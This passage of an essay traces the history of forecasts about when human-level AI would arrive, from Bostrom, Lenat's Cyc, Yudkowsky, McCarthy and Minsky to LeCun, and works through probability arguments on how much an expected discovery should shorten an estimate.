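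- When an injury destroys part of the cortex early in life, even a large part, other areas can often take over its work.
- The cortex looks much the same everywhere. Its layers, its types of cell and the connections between them are similar across regions and even across species.
- Humans pulled ahead of other animals in a relatively short time, too short for evolution to have built much specific knowledge into the parts of the cortex that make the difference.

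Bostrom concluded that experience mostly determines how the cortex is organised, so neuroscientists might need to discover very little about its inborn structure.

The experiments are good evidence that one patch of cortex can do another's job, but weaker evidence that the patch is simple. Ferrets could learn to see with their hearing cortex even if every region shared a single design that was extremely hard to work out. The ferret and Braille studies also concern the early processing of sight and touch, which is very different from abstract thought.

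Bostrom raised two difficulties himself. The first is that people who lose the hippocampus, an older part of the brain, can no longer learn new facts, and no other area takes over. He treated this as an exception among the more primitive regions, but it matters more than that for his argument, because the storage of facts was what Hebbian learning could not explain. The second is that whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people but no abstract language. He answered that a simple difference might account for this, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, or a change in a few basic parameters of the human cortex. That may be right, but nobody in 1997 knew what the difference was, and even a simple one can take a long time to find, so neuroscientists would have had one more thing to discover.

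Bostrom's estimate was "A wild guess: something like fifteen years", which from 1997 gives 2012. He meant the time needed to learn enough about the brain's basic principles to use them in a computer, not to understand the brain completely or model its biology realistically. He told readers who found this too optimistic that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier, and that better tools were on the way. Researchers would soon record from many neurons at once, and they were getting better brain scanners, faster computers for simulations, and drugs that acted on particular types of receptor.

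Bostrom accepted that the guess might still underestimate the difficulty. The new tools were a good reason to expect faster progress, but forecasting a date also required knowing how much remained to be learned, and nobody knew that. His paper also gave two slightly different estimates. In his discussion of hardware, he wrote that people might know enough about the cortex to simulate it efficiently by 2004 to 2008, and he referred readers to a later discussion for the reasons, but in that discussion he gave 2012.

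### From 2012 to the first third of the century

A human-level machine of this kind needs both the computer and the discovery, so its date depends on whichever comes later. Bostrom did not work out this combined date, but his hardware dates and the ten years he allowed for AI researchers to catch up with the fastest supercomputers are enough to do so.

| Power needed (ops) | First supercomputer | AI researchers, at the latest | Discovery | Both in place |
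|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 | 2018 | 2012 | 2012 to 2018 |
| 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 | 2034 | 2012 | 2015 to 2034 |

The whole range runs from 2012 to 2034, which is nearly "the first third" of the century. The guess about neuroscience sets only the early end. If the discovery came ten years late, in 2022, a forecaster who believed the higher figure for the brain could still arrive at 2034. Bostrom's headline forecast could therefore hold even if his wild guess was wrong, as long as his list was complete.

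The calculation also leaves no time for people to turn the principles into a working program, or for the program to learn. Bostrom wanted a machine that learns like a child. Children take years to learn, though a machine could perhaps do it faster.

Bostrom expected superintelligence to come soon after human-level machines, for several reasons. Like Yudkowsky, he pointed out that the same program would think faster on newer hardware. Machines could also copy skills from one another without repeating the training, and investors would have more reason to pay for improvements once machines were close to human ability.

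In the postscripts he added over the next decade, Bostrom reported more progress on hardware than on software, where he said progress was harder to quantify. By October 2005 the fastest supercomputer had passed the lower estimate of the brain's processing power, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he still saw no major one, although more people had become interested in the subject. The same postscript includes his clarification that superintelligence by 2033 was less likely than not. He presented this as what he had meant all along, so it would be wrong to say that he lowered his estimate because the discovery had not come.

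His 2000 paper *When Machines Outsmart Humans* had already been more cautious. AI Impacts summarises it as an argument for taking seriously the prospect of human-level AI before 2050. The paper considered both software based on the brain's principles and uploading, which means scanning a particular person's brain and running a copy of it on a computer.

By 2012, neuroscientists had not agreed on a set of learning rules. The systems that later did best learned by backpropagation, which Bostrom had thought would not scale.

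### Cyc and learning by reading

Bostrom mentioned one rival approach, Cyc (short for "encyclopedia"), a project to write down common sense in a form that a computer could reason with. He dismissed it, doubting that it would ever convince a sceptic that superintelligence was near. Douglas Lenat had started the project in 1984 at MCC, a research company in Texas, after building some of the best-known learning programs of the time.

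Those programs learned for a while and then stopped. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, blamed this on how little knowledge they contained. People mostly learn things that lie just beyond what they already know, so someone who knows more learns faster. His most advanced program, Eurisko, contained a tiny fraction of a six-year-old's knowledge, so it had almost nothing to build on.

Lenat saw two solutions. One was to discover everything that evolution has built into a newborn child, put it into a machine with a suitable body, and let the machine play, bump into walls and go to kindergarten. Bostrom proposed something close to this eight years later. The other, which Lenat chose, was to type in the tens of millions of facts and rules of thumb that "everybody knows". Once the program knew enough, people could teach it in the ordinary way, by giving it things to read, asking it questions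 and helping it with the difficult parts.

The facts he had in mind are too obvious for any encyclopedia to include. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the example that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. A reader needs knowledge of this sort all the time. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" are the police, but if the last words are "they advocated violence", "they" are the demonstrators. Lenat believed that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases, so a program could not learn to read until somebody had given it common sense. (Language models, which start from the statistics of text, now handle sentences like these easily.)

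In 1989 Cyc held about half a million entries. Lenat expected it to hold about 5 million by the middle of 1990 and about 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point he expected a "crossover", after which it would be cheaper to let the program enlarge itself from online texts than to keep typing in entries. He gave "September 1, 1994" as a tongue-in-cheek answer to the question in his title.

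Lenat also had some evidence that the plan was working. He had worried that people entering facts would use one term in different senses, or enter the same thing under different names, making the collection harder to extend as it grew. Instead, each new fact was taking less work than the one before. This is better evidence than Bostrom could offer because it comes from the project itself. But it was only evidence that entering facts by hand was getting easier, and Lenat needed the program to be able to read.

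In November 1995, a year after the expected crossover, Lenat reported that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point". His team had entered about a million general statements by hand, and the program had inferred and stored millions more. He now described a million hand-written statements as the critical mass that the project had aimed for since the early 1980s. The 1989 and 1995 figures may not be comparable, because an entry in 1989 was not necessarily the same as a statement in 1995. Lenat said that the exact count did not matter. He may well have been right, but a forecast that depends on reaching a critical mass is hard to test when the size of that mass is uncertain.

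Lenat also wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had begun the project "knowing we had little chance of success", but his hopes for the following ten years were "very high". In June 2002 he told the Los Angeles Times that the project stood "on the threshold of success". In the abstract of a later talk, *Computers versus Common Sense*, he asked why HAL had still not arrived, answered that computers lacked common sense, and promised a realistic timetable.

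In 2016, Cyc still had not reached the point where it could learn by reading. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a new company called Lucid was selling businesses the use of Cyc. One of its projects helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies, which required the developers to add new information to the knowledge base and build an interface that would accept doctors' questions in ordinary English. These were useful improvements, but a program that had learned to read would have needed much less help with either.

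Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, judged that the project had failed. He put its final size at about 30 million assertions, after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. That size is thirty times the critical mass Lenat named in 1995, and well within the 1989 figure of "tens of millions". Lenat's team built most of what he had said was missing, and Cyc still did not begin to learn on its own, so a late discovery does not fully explain the failure. Perhaps Cyc needed far more facts than anyone expected. It seems more likely that hand-written facts were not the main thing that learning programs lacked, since Cyc showed no sign of starting to learn by itself as it grew.

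### Yudkowsky's seed program

Yudkowsky called Eurisko the best existing example of a "seed AI", by which he meant a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. Each redesign makes it better at the next one, until it is more intelligent than people. The idea shortens a forecast because programmers have to write only the first version.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set 2010 as the target for finishing a seed AI, and preferred 2005. The target was a deadline for beating nanotechnology, the manufacture of things atom by atom, which he feared people would use to destroy humanity. He said it was not the most likely date. In 1999 he had guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest. A target chosen for this reason is not evidence of how hard the work is, and people who later quoted either year from this document as his prediction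 were mistaken.

He did not think the work would be easy, either. He rejected the idea that intelligence comes from a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, which was roughly what Bostrom hoped. He thought a real mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, so he planned to recruit volunteers to write the core of the program and to build an industry around it, starting with AI tools that helped programmers find their mistakes.

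Within about a year he had changed his mind. In July 2000 he and others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and he added a notice to the plan that much of it was obsolete. He now thought a private research team might be able to do the job, mainly because he understood seed AI better.

Yudkowsky's expected date for the singularity also moved closer. In January 2001 a mailing list member recalled that it had gone from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, and asked what had changed. Yudkowsky answered that he used to imagine the whole human race pooling its computers and programming skill to build the first seed AI. Since then, he wrote, "I figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network" (a cluster of ordinary computers). His range still extended to 2020, but he now considered 2025 "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date.

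Yudkowsky listed the discovery first among the reasons for his forecast, but another reason could have moved the date without any discovery about programs. A neuron can fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain needs many neurons to do work that a fast processor could do one step at a time. He concluded that a computer would need only a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the power he had thought. He had previously expected hardware equal to a brain, at 10^17 operations per second, in 2025. A cut of that size removes the need for ten to thirteen doublings, or about 15 to 20 years at one doubling every 18 months. That brings the date forward to between 2005 and 2010, a range that includes his new date of 2008.

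Another member of the list, Samantha Atkins, asked where she could read the design and what evidence there was for it. Yudkowsky replied that he had said only that he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down. He said the institute would first obtain tax-exempt status. He would then work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start on it, raise money, and hire the engineers. He also addressed the argument about neurons, telling her that he had a responsibility to make his best guess from the best argument he had, whether or not anyone had reviewed it.

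That is a fair reply for someone deciding what to do with his own life, though it gives other people very little evidence. An outsider could count the entries in Cyc, but the only sign that this discovery was near was one person's feeling that he had made it.

The institute got its tax-exempt status, as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* reported, and began to develop a programming language called Flare to help with the work, but it never built the seed AI. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, found little sign that the technical writing of those years had been useful to later AI research. He admitted that he had not properly read some of it and had deliberately picked out poor predictions, so his essay is not a balanced account of Yudkowsky's record.

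Yudkowsky withdrew the claim himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he described looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 AI proposals and realising that he had to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet." He was frightened because he had come to believe that a machine built to his plans would have killed everyone, since he did not know how to make it share human aims. Garfinkel points out that the retraction is about this danger and does not deal with the missed dates. Even so, Yudkowsky did give up the belief that had been his main reason for predicting 2008.

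Yudkowsky still thought that a small group with the right theory could build AI. Garfinkel quotes a text from about 2005 in which Yudkowsky was looking for a few brilliant programmers to build it from a deeper theory than the one he had published.

### The missing piece since then

Others have continued to make such forecasts. In 2007 Peter Voss predicted human-level AI in less than ten years and probably less than five because, according to AI Impacts, he believed that other researchers were taking unnecessarily difficult routes and that shortcuts probably existed. Jeff Hawkins, founder of the handheld computer company Palm, had a theory of intelligence based on how the brain uses memory to predict what comes next. In 2005 he said he would be surprised if genuinely intelligent machines took more than fifteen years, according to Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects predictions about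 AI. By the site's assessment, no machine had met the standard of his theory by 2020.

In the mid-2020s the usual candidate for the missing piece is continual learning, meaning learning that continues after training. A company trains a language model on an enormous amount of text and other data, then releases it with its connections fixed. The model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, and software can save notes for it to read later, but neither changes its connections. A new employee, by contrast, gets better at the job every month. If researchers found a reliable way for models to do the same, a model that started out only fairly good at a job could become very good at it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the podcast on which Legg gave his 2023 interview, both count continual learning among the things AI still lacks.

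According to the same website, Hassabis expected in 2024 that human-level AI would arrive in five to ten years, so between 2029 and 2034. In 2026 he said it might come around 2030, give or take a year. The late end of his range had moved from 2034 to 2031, and the early end was still 2029. The website does not give his reasons, so it is unclear how much of the change came from progress on any particular missing piece.

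Hassabis is in a better position to make such a forecast than Bostrom or Lenat was. In the 1990s no program could hold a conversation or write useful software, and a forecaster had to assume that one discovery would bring all of that at once. Programs now do both, so a forecaster who says only one or two things are missing has to assume much less. Researchers can also test a proposed method of continual learning on a working model and see within months whether the model improves.

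Lenat's crossover is still an awkward precedent, because he too was waiting for a machine to reach the point where it could keep learning without its makers. Someone who expects continual learning to complete the list has to explain why a model that can keep learning would also acquire other abilities, such as judging well what to work on or noticing its own mistakes during a year-long project. It might acquire these through working, as people partly do. If it doesn't, researchers could solve continual learning on schedule and still need something else.

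## The view that missing discoveries make the date unknowable

John McCarthy, like Bostrom and Lenat, believed that faster computers would not be enough for AI. But he thought AI also needed fundamental ideas that nobody had yet had, and that this made it impossible to predict a year. Hassabis can name a discovery that he thinks AI still needs, and researchers can test candidates for it, but McCarthy did not think the field had reached that stage.

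### McCarthy's Einsteins

McCarthy was joking in 1977 when he asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", but he was serious about the order. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was the kind of vast engineering effort that governments can plan and pay for. It could start only because physicists had already made the necessary discoveries. McCarthy wanted "the Einsteins first" because AI had no such theory to build on, and funding can't guarantee a theory by a particular year. So he gave a range of five to 500 years. Muehlhauser found that he gave the same range for domestic robots in 1978. Moravec remembers the line as "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", which leaves out the engineering.

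In February 1998 McCarthy posted the essay for general readers explaining why he gave no date. In the April 2000 version, he wrote that "a few people" expected to reach human-level intelligence by writing many more programs of the existing kinds and assembling vast collections of facts. This nearly describes Lenat's project, Cyc. McCarthy said most researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary.

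McCarthy also had a test for whether an idea was missing. If people do a task better than computers, or if computers need far more computation to do it equally well, programmers do not understand the mental mechanisms the task requires. Chess programs failed the test because Deep Blue did many millions of times as much computation as a human player. Go programs failed it more badly. Human players divide a Go position into smaller areas, analyse each one, and then work out how the areas affect one another. Programs could not do this and played very badly, despite considerable effort by programmers. He called this a "scandalous weakness" and expected researchers to overcome it "sooner or later".

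In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. AlphaGo had learned from records of human games and from playing against itself, so its makers never had to write down how people divide up the board. McCarthy was right that the Go programs of the 1990s lacked something important. But his test assumes that programmers must understand a mental mechanism before a machine can do without brute force, whereas AlphaGo learned much of what it needed.

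McCarthy did have some idea of what was missing. His lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* set out to describe the problems that remained whatever method researchers used, including how a program should represent what it knows and how it should reason. He also complained that people wanted to exploit existing discoveries and had redefined AI to suit, leaving the hard parts to humans. But being able to name a problem is little help in predicting when someone will solve it. Researchers had worked on common sense since the 1950s, and McCarthy still considered it the area where AI was furthest from human level.

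### Minsky's explanation

Marvin Minsky agreed that the central ideas were missing, and he blamed his colleagues for not looking for them. *HAL Origins*, an online copy of the introduction to *HAL's Legacy* (1997), summarises his chapter. He argued that good early progress made researchers overconfident, and that they moved on to practical problems such as chess and speech recognition before they understood learning, reasoning and creativity in general. If they continued like this, he expected them to produce a growing collection of "dumb experts" and no intelligent machine.

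If Minsky was right, the date depended partly on what researchers chose to work on. More people looking for general principles would presumably have found them sooner. McCarthy's account made it less clear that extra people would help. He thought both main approaches to AI would eventually succeed, but he described them as a race in which "both racers seem to be walking".

Other contributors to the book had other candidates for what was missing:

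- Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, also thought researchers had overlooked deep principles, but he expected to find them in the study of complex systems, in which simple parts produce complicated behaviour.
- Lenat thought that no single principle was missing, only the common sense that his team was typing into Cyc.
- The philosopher Daniel Dennett stressed that a machine must explore the world and learn from it.
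- Kurzweil thought people already knew what to do, which was to scan a brain and copy it.

All of them accepted that human-level AI was possible, but they disagreed about how to get there. This disagreement supports McCarthy's view better than his own list of problems does. If the leading people in a field can't agree on what the missing discovery is, none of them is in a good position to say when it will come, although one of them may happen to be right.

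Even so, people ruled some dates out, since it is much easier to tell that AI is not imminent than to predict when it will arrive. The book's introduction states that there was "no chance" of AI at HAL's level by 2001, regardless of funding or insight. This forecast looked only four years ahead, and it was correct.

### The memory of failed promises

Many researchers also avoided giving dates because they had seen what happened after earlier predictions failed. The machine translation and Lighthill reports had led governments to cut funding, and researchers who remembered the cuts were nervous when money came back in the 1980s. Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT, told *Fortune* in 1982 that scientists had exaggerated more and more when funding was hard to get. He worried that the new fashion would create "romantic expectations" and end in disappointment, "as happened before".

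Two years later, senior researchers discussed this fear in public at a conference in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. The chair, Drew McDermott of Yale University, spoke of "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. According to *A History of AI*, companies were then starting AI groups whose members knew the subject only from a single book and a one-day course. McDermott asked the audience to imagine that in five years the big strategic projects and all the new companies had failed. To prevent an "AI winter", he said, researchers had to discipline themselves and educate the public.

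The panel was mostly worried about commercial products, but a researcher who took McDermott's advice would also have been unlikely to announce a date for human-level intelligence. A wrong date might harm the whole field, and the researcher had little to gain from a correct one, because they would probably have retired by then.

The lack of published forecasts from academic researchers in the following years is only weak evidence that they thought AI was far away. Some of them, like McCarthy, thought that nobody could know the date, and others may have had a date in mind and kept it to themselves.

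### The first-step fallacy

Researchers had another reason to distrust optimistic dates, which was that people infer too much from early success. The 1982 *Fortune* article described a "first-step fallacy", the belief that once a simple system works, its makers are on the way to a useful machine with real intelligence. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who raised it in the 1960s. He compares the mistake to climbing a hill and concluding that you will reach the sky if you keep going.

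In early AI the second step often failed because of the combinatorial explosion. A program that tries every possibility works well when there are few of them, but their number multiplies with each step. In chess, for example, White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 possible sequences of moves. After five moves by each side there are trillions. A program could therefore succeed completely with a handful of toy blocks, and researchers would still learn almost nothing about how it would perform in a real room.

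McCarthy gives an example of a different kind of missing step. In 1974 a program called MYCIN diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments, and within its limits it did better than practising doctors. But it had no concept of a patient, a hospital, death, or events happening in time. The experts who supplied its rules knew about all of these, and its users had to know about them too. Adding more rules about bacteria would not have enabled it to do all of a doctor's work.

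Dreyfus had criticised AI on similar grounds since 1965, when he wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. AI researchers mostly ignored him. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak, but after reading it he decided that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He adds that Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the time. Taken literally, those claims were wrong, because digital computers later did such things.

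The fallacy is a good reason not to assume that an early demonstration will lead to a finished machine, but it doesn't show that such demonstrations never lead to one. A vision program that followed a white line at 1 MIPS really was a first step towards one that followed a road at 100 MIPS. In 1998 the only reliable way to tell such steps from the ones that led nowhere was to try the next step.

### Effort and insight

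In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) explain more generally why a missing idea is hard to date. They divide forecasts into those that depend on "grind" (a lot of hard work and money) and those that depend on "insight" (new and unexpected ideas).

People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take. Managers can often estimate the length of a project if they aren't working on it themselves. Video game publishers usually announce release dates that are too early but not absurd, even though games involve a lot of creative work, because they have seen how long each stage took in the past. Nobody has such experience with insight. Mathematicians have tried since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and they seldom predict when somebody will succeed.

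Forecasting AI is harder still, because AI researchers do not know which insights they need, whereas mathematicians at least know exactly what they are trying to prove. Armstrong and Sotala say it would help if any one of several different insights were enough. If there were five, each with an independent 10% chance of arriving in the next decade, the chance of at least one arriving would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. But they add that a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming that each insight would be enough on its own.

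Armstrong and Sotala apply the distinction to forecasts of the "Moore's law hence AI" type. Forecasters who argue this way treat AI as a matter of grind alone, so they have to show that no new insight is necessary, but they often don't. Armstrong and Sotala cite Bostrom's 1998 paper as an example. This is a little unfair, because Bostrom did include the neuroscience that programmers would need, though he admitted that its date was a guess.

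Their distinction between grind and insight is useful but less sharp than it looks. They call Moore's law the ultimate example of grind, yet engineers kept it going by inventing new ways to make chips. Those inventions were insights too, but so many people made so many of them that the ones that came early offset the ones that came late.

The arrival of AI can be much easier to date if it depends on many small discoveries than if it depends on one. Suppose AI needs a single discovery, which has the same chance of being made each year until somebody makes it, and which takes 50 years on average. There is a 90% chance that it will take between about 3 and 150 years, which is nearly useless as a forecast. Now suppose AI needs 100 small discoveries, one after another, each taking six months on average. The average total is still 50 years, but the 90% range shrinks to between about 42 and 59 years.

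McCarthy's conclusion therefore depends on how many ideas are missing and how large they are, not just on whether any are missing. His talk of Einsteins suggests that he expected a few large ones. Kurzweil assumed the opposite. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains that he accepted that each technology improves quickly for a while and then levels off, but argued that a new one always takes over, so that progress as a whole stays on a smooth curve. This is plausible for computer prices, which people have recorded for a century, but much less certain for ideas about intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure.

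Fisher and Severini also quote an early article in which Vinge accepted McCarthy's premise but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In 1983 he wrote that the technical process that would lead to the singularity "cannot yet be predicted", but that this was "not important", because he was more certain of the outcome than of the route. One can be confident that somebody will find a way without knowing which way, but that doesn't tell us when. When Vinge named a date ten years later, he based it largely on the trend in hardware.

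### Unknown does not mean distant

A breakthrough that nobody can date may still come soon, though people sometimes assume it is a long way off. The history of nuclear power shows this. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and, by his own account, soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, each of those could strike another atom, and the reaction would sustain itself.

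Rutherford was right that the method he knew, firing particles at atoms from outside, used far more energy than it produced. He wrongly concluded from this that every other method would fail too. Although he knew more about the nucleus than almost anyone alive, he did not realize that the idea he lacked was so close.

But Szilard did not know which element would behave this way. Physicists did not learn that uranium atoms could split until the end of 1938, and the first controlled chain reaction was in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the speech. The case also became famous because it is surprising, and people rarely retell cases in which an expert dismissed an idea and was still right a century later.

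In a 1963 article, Claude Shannon put intelligent machines a long way off, but he compared AI research to "scientific wildcatting", or drilling for oil where nobody has found any, with "many dry holes, a few gushers". He warned that forecasters extend past trends and cannot foresee sudden changes, so they predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane. Shannon expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within a decade or two unless there was a real breakthrough in knowledge of the brain. This is more useful than simply refusing to give a date, because he said what would change his mind.

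A writer who refuses to give a date may still believe that AI is far off. The introduction to *HAL's Legacy* gives no year for human-level AI, but its author expected common sense and the representation of meaning to "occupy science for many decades to come". This was still a forecast, and it turned out to be a risky one, because within three decades programs could converse about almost anything.

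McCarthy's range also leaves his own expectation unclear, since, as Muehlhauser points out, that depends on how he spread his probability over those 495 years. Counting from 1977, the single discovery in the earlier calculation, with an average wait of 50 years, has a 90% chance of arriving within McCarthy's range and a median date of about 2012. If the average wait is 165 years instead, the chance is 92%, but the median date is about 2091. Two people could therefore both have said "five to 500 years" and disagreed by almost 80 years about when to expect the machine.

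So McCarthy's "therefore" is too strong if it means that nothing can be said about the date. Someone deciding whether to fund safety research, or what to study at university, will act on some rough probability whether or not an expert supplies one. McCarthy was justified in refusing to name a year, and his 1977 range was a reasonable way to express his uncertainty. It would have been more useful if he had also said how likely he thought the date was to fall within the first fifty years.

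### The view in the 2020s

Many researchers still accept McCarthy's premise. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which hosted the 1984 panel under an earlier name, surveyed researchers for its March 2025 report on the future of the field. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence.

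This is good evidence that more than a few critics believed ideas were missing. But the question was whether present methods would be enough, not when AI would arrive, so a respondent could have answered "very unlikely" and still have expected the missing idea within five years. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Since 2024, developers have improved language models partly by making them larger and partly by training them to work through problems at length before they answer. A respondent might count the second as a new idea or as a current approach. The respondents also answered before the models of 2026 existed, and some may have changed their minds since.

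Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known critic of language models within the field. In 2026 he still maintained that they will not lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that a machine cannot learn enough about the physical world from text, and that it needs an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions and to plan. He has gone further than McCarthy did in naming what is missing, and he is trying to build it. If he is right, the rapid improvement of language models is a poor guide to when human-level intelligence will arrive. But his argument doesn't imply that the date is distant, since his own approach, or somebody else's, could start to work at any time.

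## How far an expected discovery should shorten an estimate

Someone who expects LeCun's approach to work soon, or expects a solution to continual learning, has a reason to bring a forecast forward. It is harder to say by how many years. The usual argument is that a discovery is near, so machine intelligence is near too. This needs four premises:

1. Human-level machines need the discovery.
2. Somebody will make it soon.
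3. Nothing else is missing.
4. Computers are fast enough, or will be by the time somebody makes the discovery.

A forecaster who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 41% sure that all four are true.

The date of an expected discovery does not matter to the estimate if human-level machines don't need that discovery. For example, Bostrom was waiting for the brain's learning rules, but the programs that later did best did not use them.

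The date AI arrives depends on whichever requirement is met last, as it did in Bostrom's forecast, so if any of the other premises fails, AI arrives later. Suppose computers will be fast enough in 2025 and researchers will make the only missing discovery in 2012. If they make it in 2005 instead, AI still arrives in 2025, because computers won't be fast enough before then.

The exception is a discovery that also reduces the computing power a machine needs. Bostrom's lower estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain depended on programmers finding a substitute for groups of neurons that took less computation. He pointed out that they might have to build a whole artificial brain before they could find one. In that case the first human-level machine would need more computing power than his lower estimate, and only later machines could use the substitute.

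A list of missing discoveries is more useful for showing that machine intelligence is not imminent than for estimating when it will arrive. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, describes forecasters who list what current systems lack, such as long-term memory or planning at several levels of detail, and then imagine the shortest possible route to a machine that has it all. This gives an earliest date, and anything missing from the list would only make the real date later. To get a likely date from the same list, the forecaster also has to believe that it is complete.

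### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and not an estimate for AI. Suppose human-level machines need three more discoveries, which researchers have to make in order, and computers are already fast enough. Each discovery comes at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, so it takes ten years on average.

The chance that researchers are still waiting for a single discovery after *t* years is e^(−0.1*t*), which falls to one half after 6.9 years. This median is shorter than the average wait because a few discoveries take a very long time. For three discoveries that must come one after another, the chance that at least one is still missing is e^(−*x*)(1 + *x* + *x*²/2), where *x* = 0.1*t*. That chance falls to one half after 26.7 years.

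The forecaster then reads a paper and concludes that somebody will probably make the first discovery within about two years, which means a rate of 0.5 a year. The table shows the median wait for human-level machines before and after the forecaster reads the paper, depending on how many discoveries are missing in total.

| Average wait for the first discovery | Three missing | Two missing | Only this one missing |
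|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 26.7 years | 16.8 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 years | 18.9 years | 9.1 years | 1.4 years |

The news lowers the median from 26.7 years to 18.9, a drop of about eight years. If the forecaster also decides that nothing else is missing, the median falls another seventeen and a half years, to 1.4. The order of these steps makes little difference. If the forecaster decided before reading the paper that the other two discoveries were not missing, that would lower the median by about twenty years, and the paper would then lower it by only five and a half.

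Most of the shortening therefore comes from the belief that no other discovery is needed. But the paper was about the first discovery and may contain no evidence about the other two. A reader who cuts 25 years from a forecast because of the paper needs a separate reason for most of the cut.

The forecaster might also be unsure whether anything else is missing. If there is a 25% chance that the first discovery is enough and a 75% chance that machines need two more, the median is 13.9 years. At even odds, the median is 5.6 years, which is a poor summary because the forecaster expects the machines either very soon or in about two decades. Giving both dates and the odds would be clearer.

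Slow computers would also limit the saving. If computers needed another 15 years to become fast enough, the 1.4 years would become 15, while the 18.9 would stay the same. The saving is also smaller if researchers can work on all three discoveries at once. The median wait is then 15.8 years, and it would fall only to 12.3 if somebody made one discovery tomorrow, because people would still have to wait for the slower of the other two.

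It is unclear how much arguments like these change people's forecast dates. Muehlhauser found that when he seemed to change someone's mind about one part of their forecast, their overall estimate rarely moved. He suspected that the parts they discussed had never determined the estimate, and that the same might be true of his own forecasts.

### Discoveries that arrive on schedule

If a forecast of when machine intelligence will arrive already allowed for a discovery, the fact that researchers made the discovery on time is no reason to change the date.

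In the example, the forecaster starts with a median date of year 27. Suppose the first discovery comes in year 10, after exactly its average wait. Two are still missing, and the median wait for those is 16.8 years, so the date is still about year 27. If the first discovery had come in year 2, the date would have become earlier, about year 19. If it had come in year 20, the forecaster should have responded to the breakthrough with a date of about year 37, later than the original one.

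This is easy to miss if the forecaster makes a new estimate every year. At the end of year 9, with nothing discovered, the median wait is still 26.7 years, so the forecast date has moved to about year 36. The discovery in year 10 brings it back to year 27. That only makes up for the nine years in which nobody discovered anything, although it looks like a gain of nine years compared with the previous year's forecast. Someone who expects a solution to continual learning in 2028, and sees one in 2028, is in the same position.

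An early discovery can shorten an estimate by more than the time it saves directly, because it is also evidence about how hard the other discoveries are. Suppose a forecaster thinks discoveries in a field are equally likely to take an average of five years or twenty. If the first one comes after two years, the odds that the field is a fast one rise to about three to one. If it comes after ten years, the odds stay roughly even.

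A discovery can also do more than people expected. If a method of continual learning turned out to give models good judgement about what to work on, the forecaster could cross off two items at once. This would be a good reason to bring the date forward even if the method arrived when expected.

### How long discoveries take

A forecast needs a rate of discovery, but nobody has a record of how long the missing ideas in AI take to find. The best data on how long hard intellectual problems stay open come from mathematics. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a study for AI Impacts, Bergal recorded when the conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were proposed and resolved. Half were still open after about a century. The best-fitting curve has a half-life of 117 years, which means an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved each year.

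That is a seventeenth of the rate in the example. At this lower rate, the median wait for three discoveries in a row would be about 450 years.

The data closely fit a constant rate, as the example assumes. At a constant rate, a conjecture that has been open for two hundred years is as likely to be resolved next year as one proposed last week, so a long wait is not evidence that an answer is near.

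Bergal lists several ways the sample could mislead. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture that somebody eventually solved, which would make the waits look too short. They may also remember the hardest conjectures best, which would make the waits look too long. I think the second problem is more serious for AI, because conjectures become famous partly by being hard to solve, while an idea that AI needs could be one that few people have looked for.

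AI Impacts has also searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. It knew of ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that had put some measure of technology more than a century ahead of its previous trend, and of 53 smaller or less certain cases. Large jumps do happen, but because the researchers went looking for them, the count does not measure how likely a particular technology is to jump in a particular decade.

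### Many small advances or a few large ones

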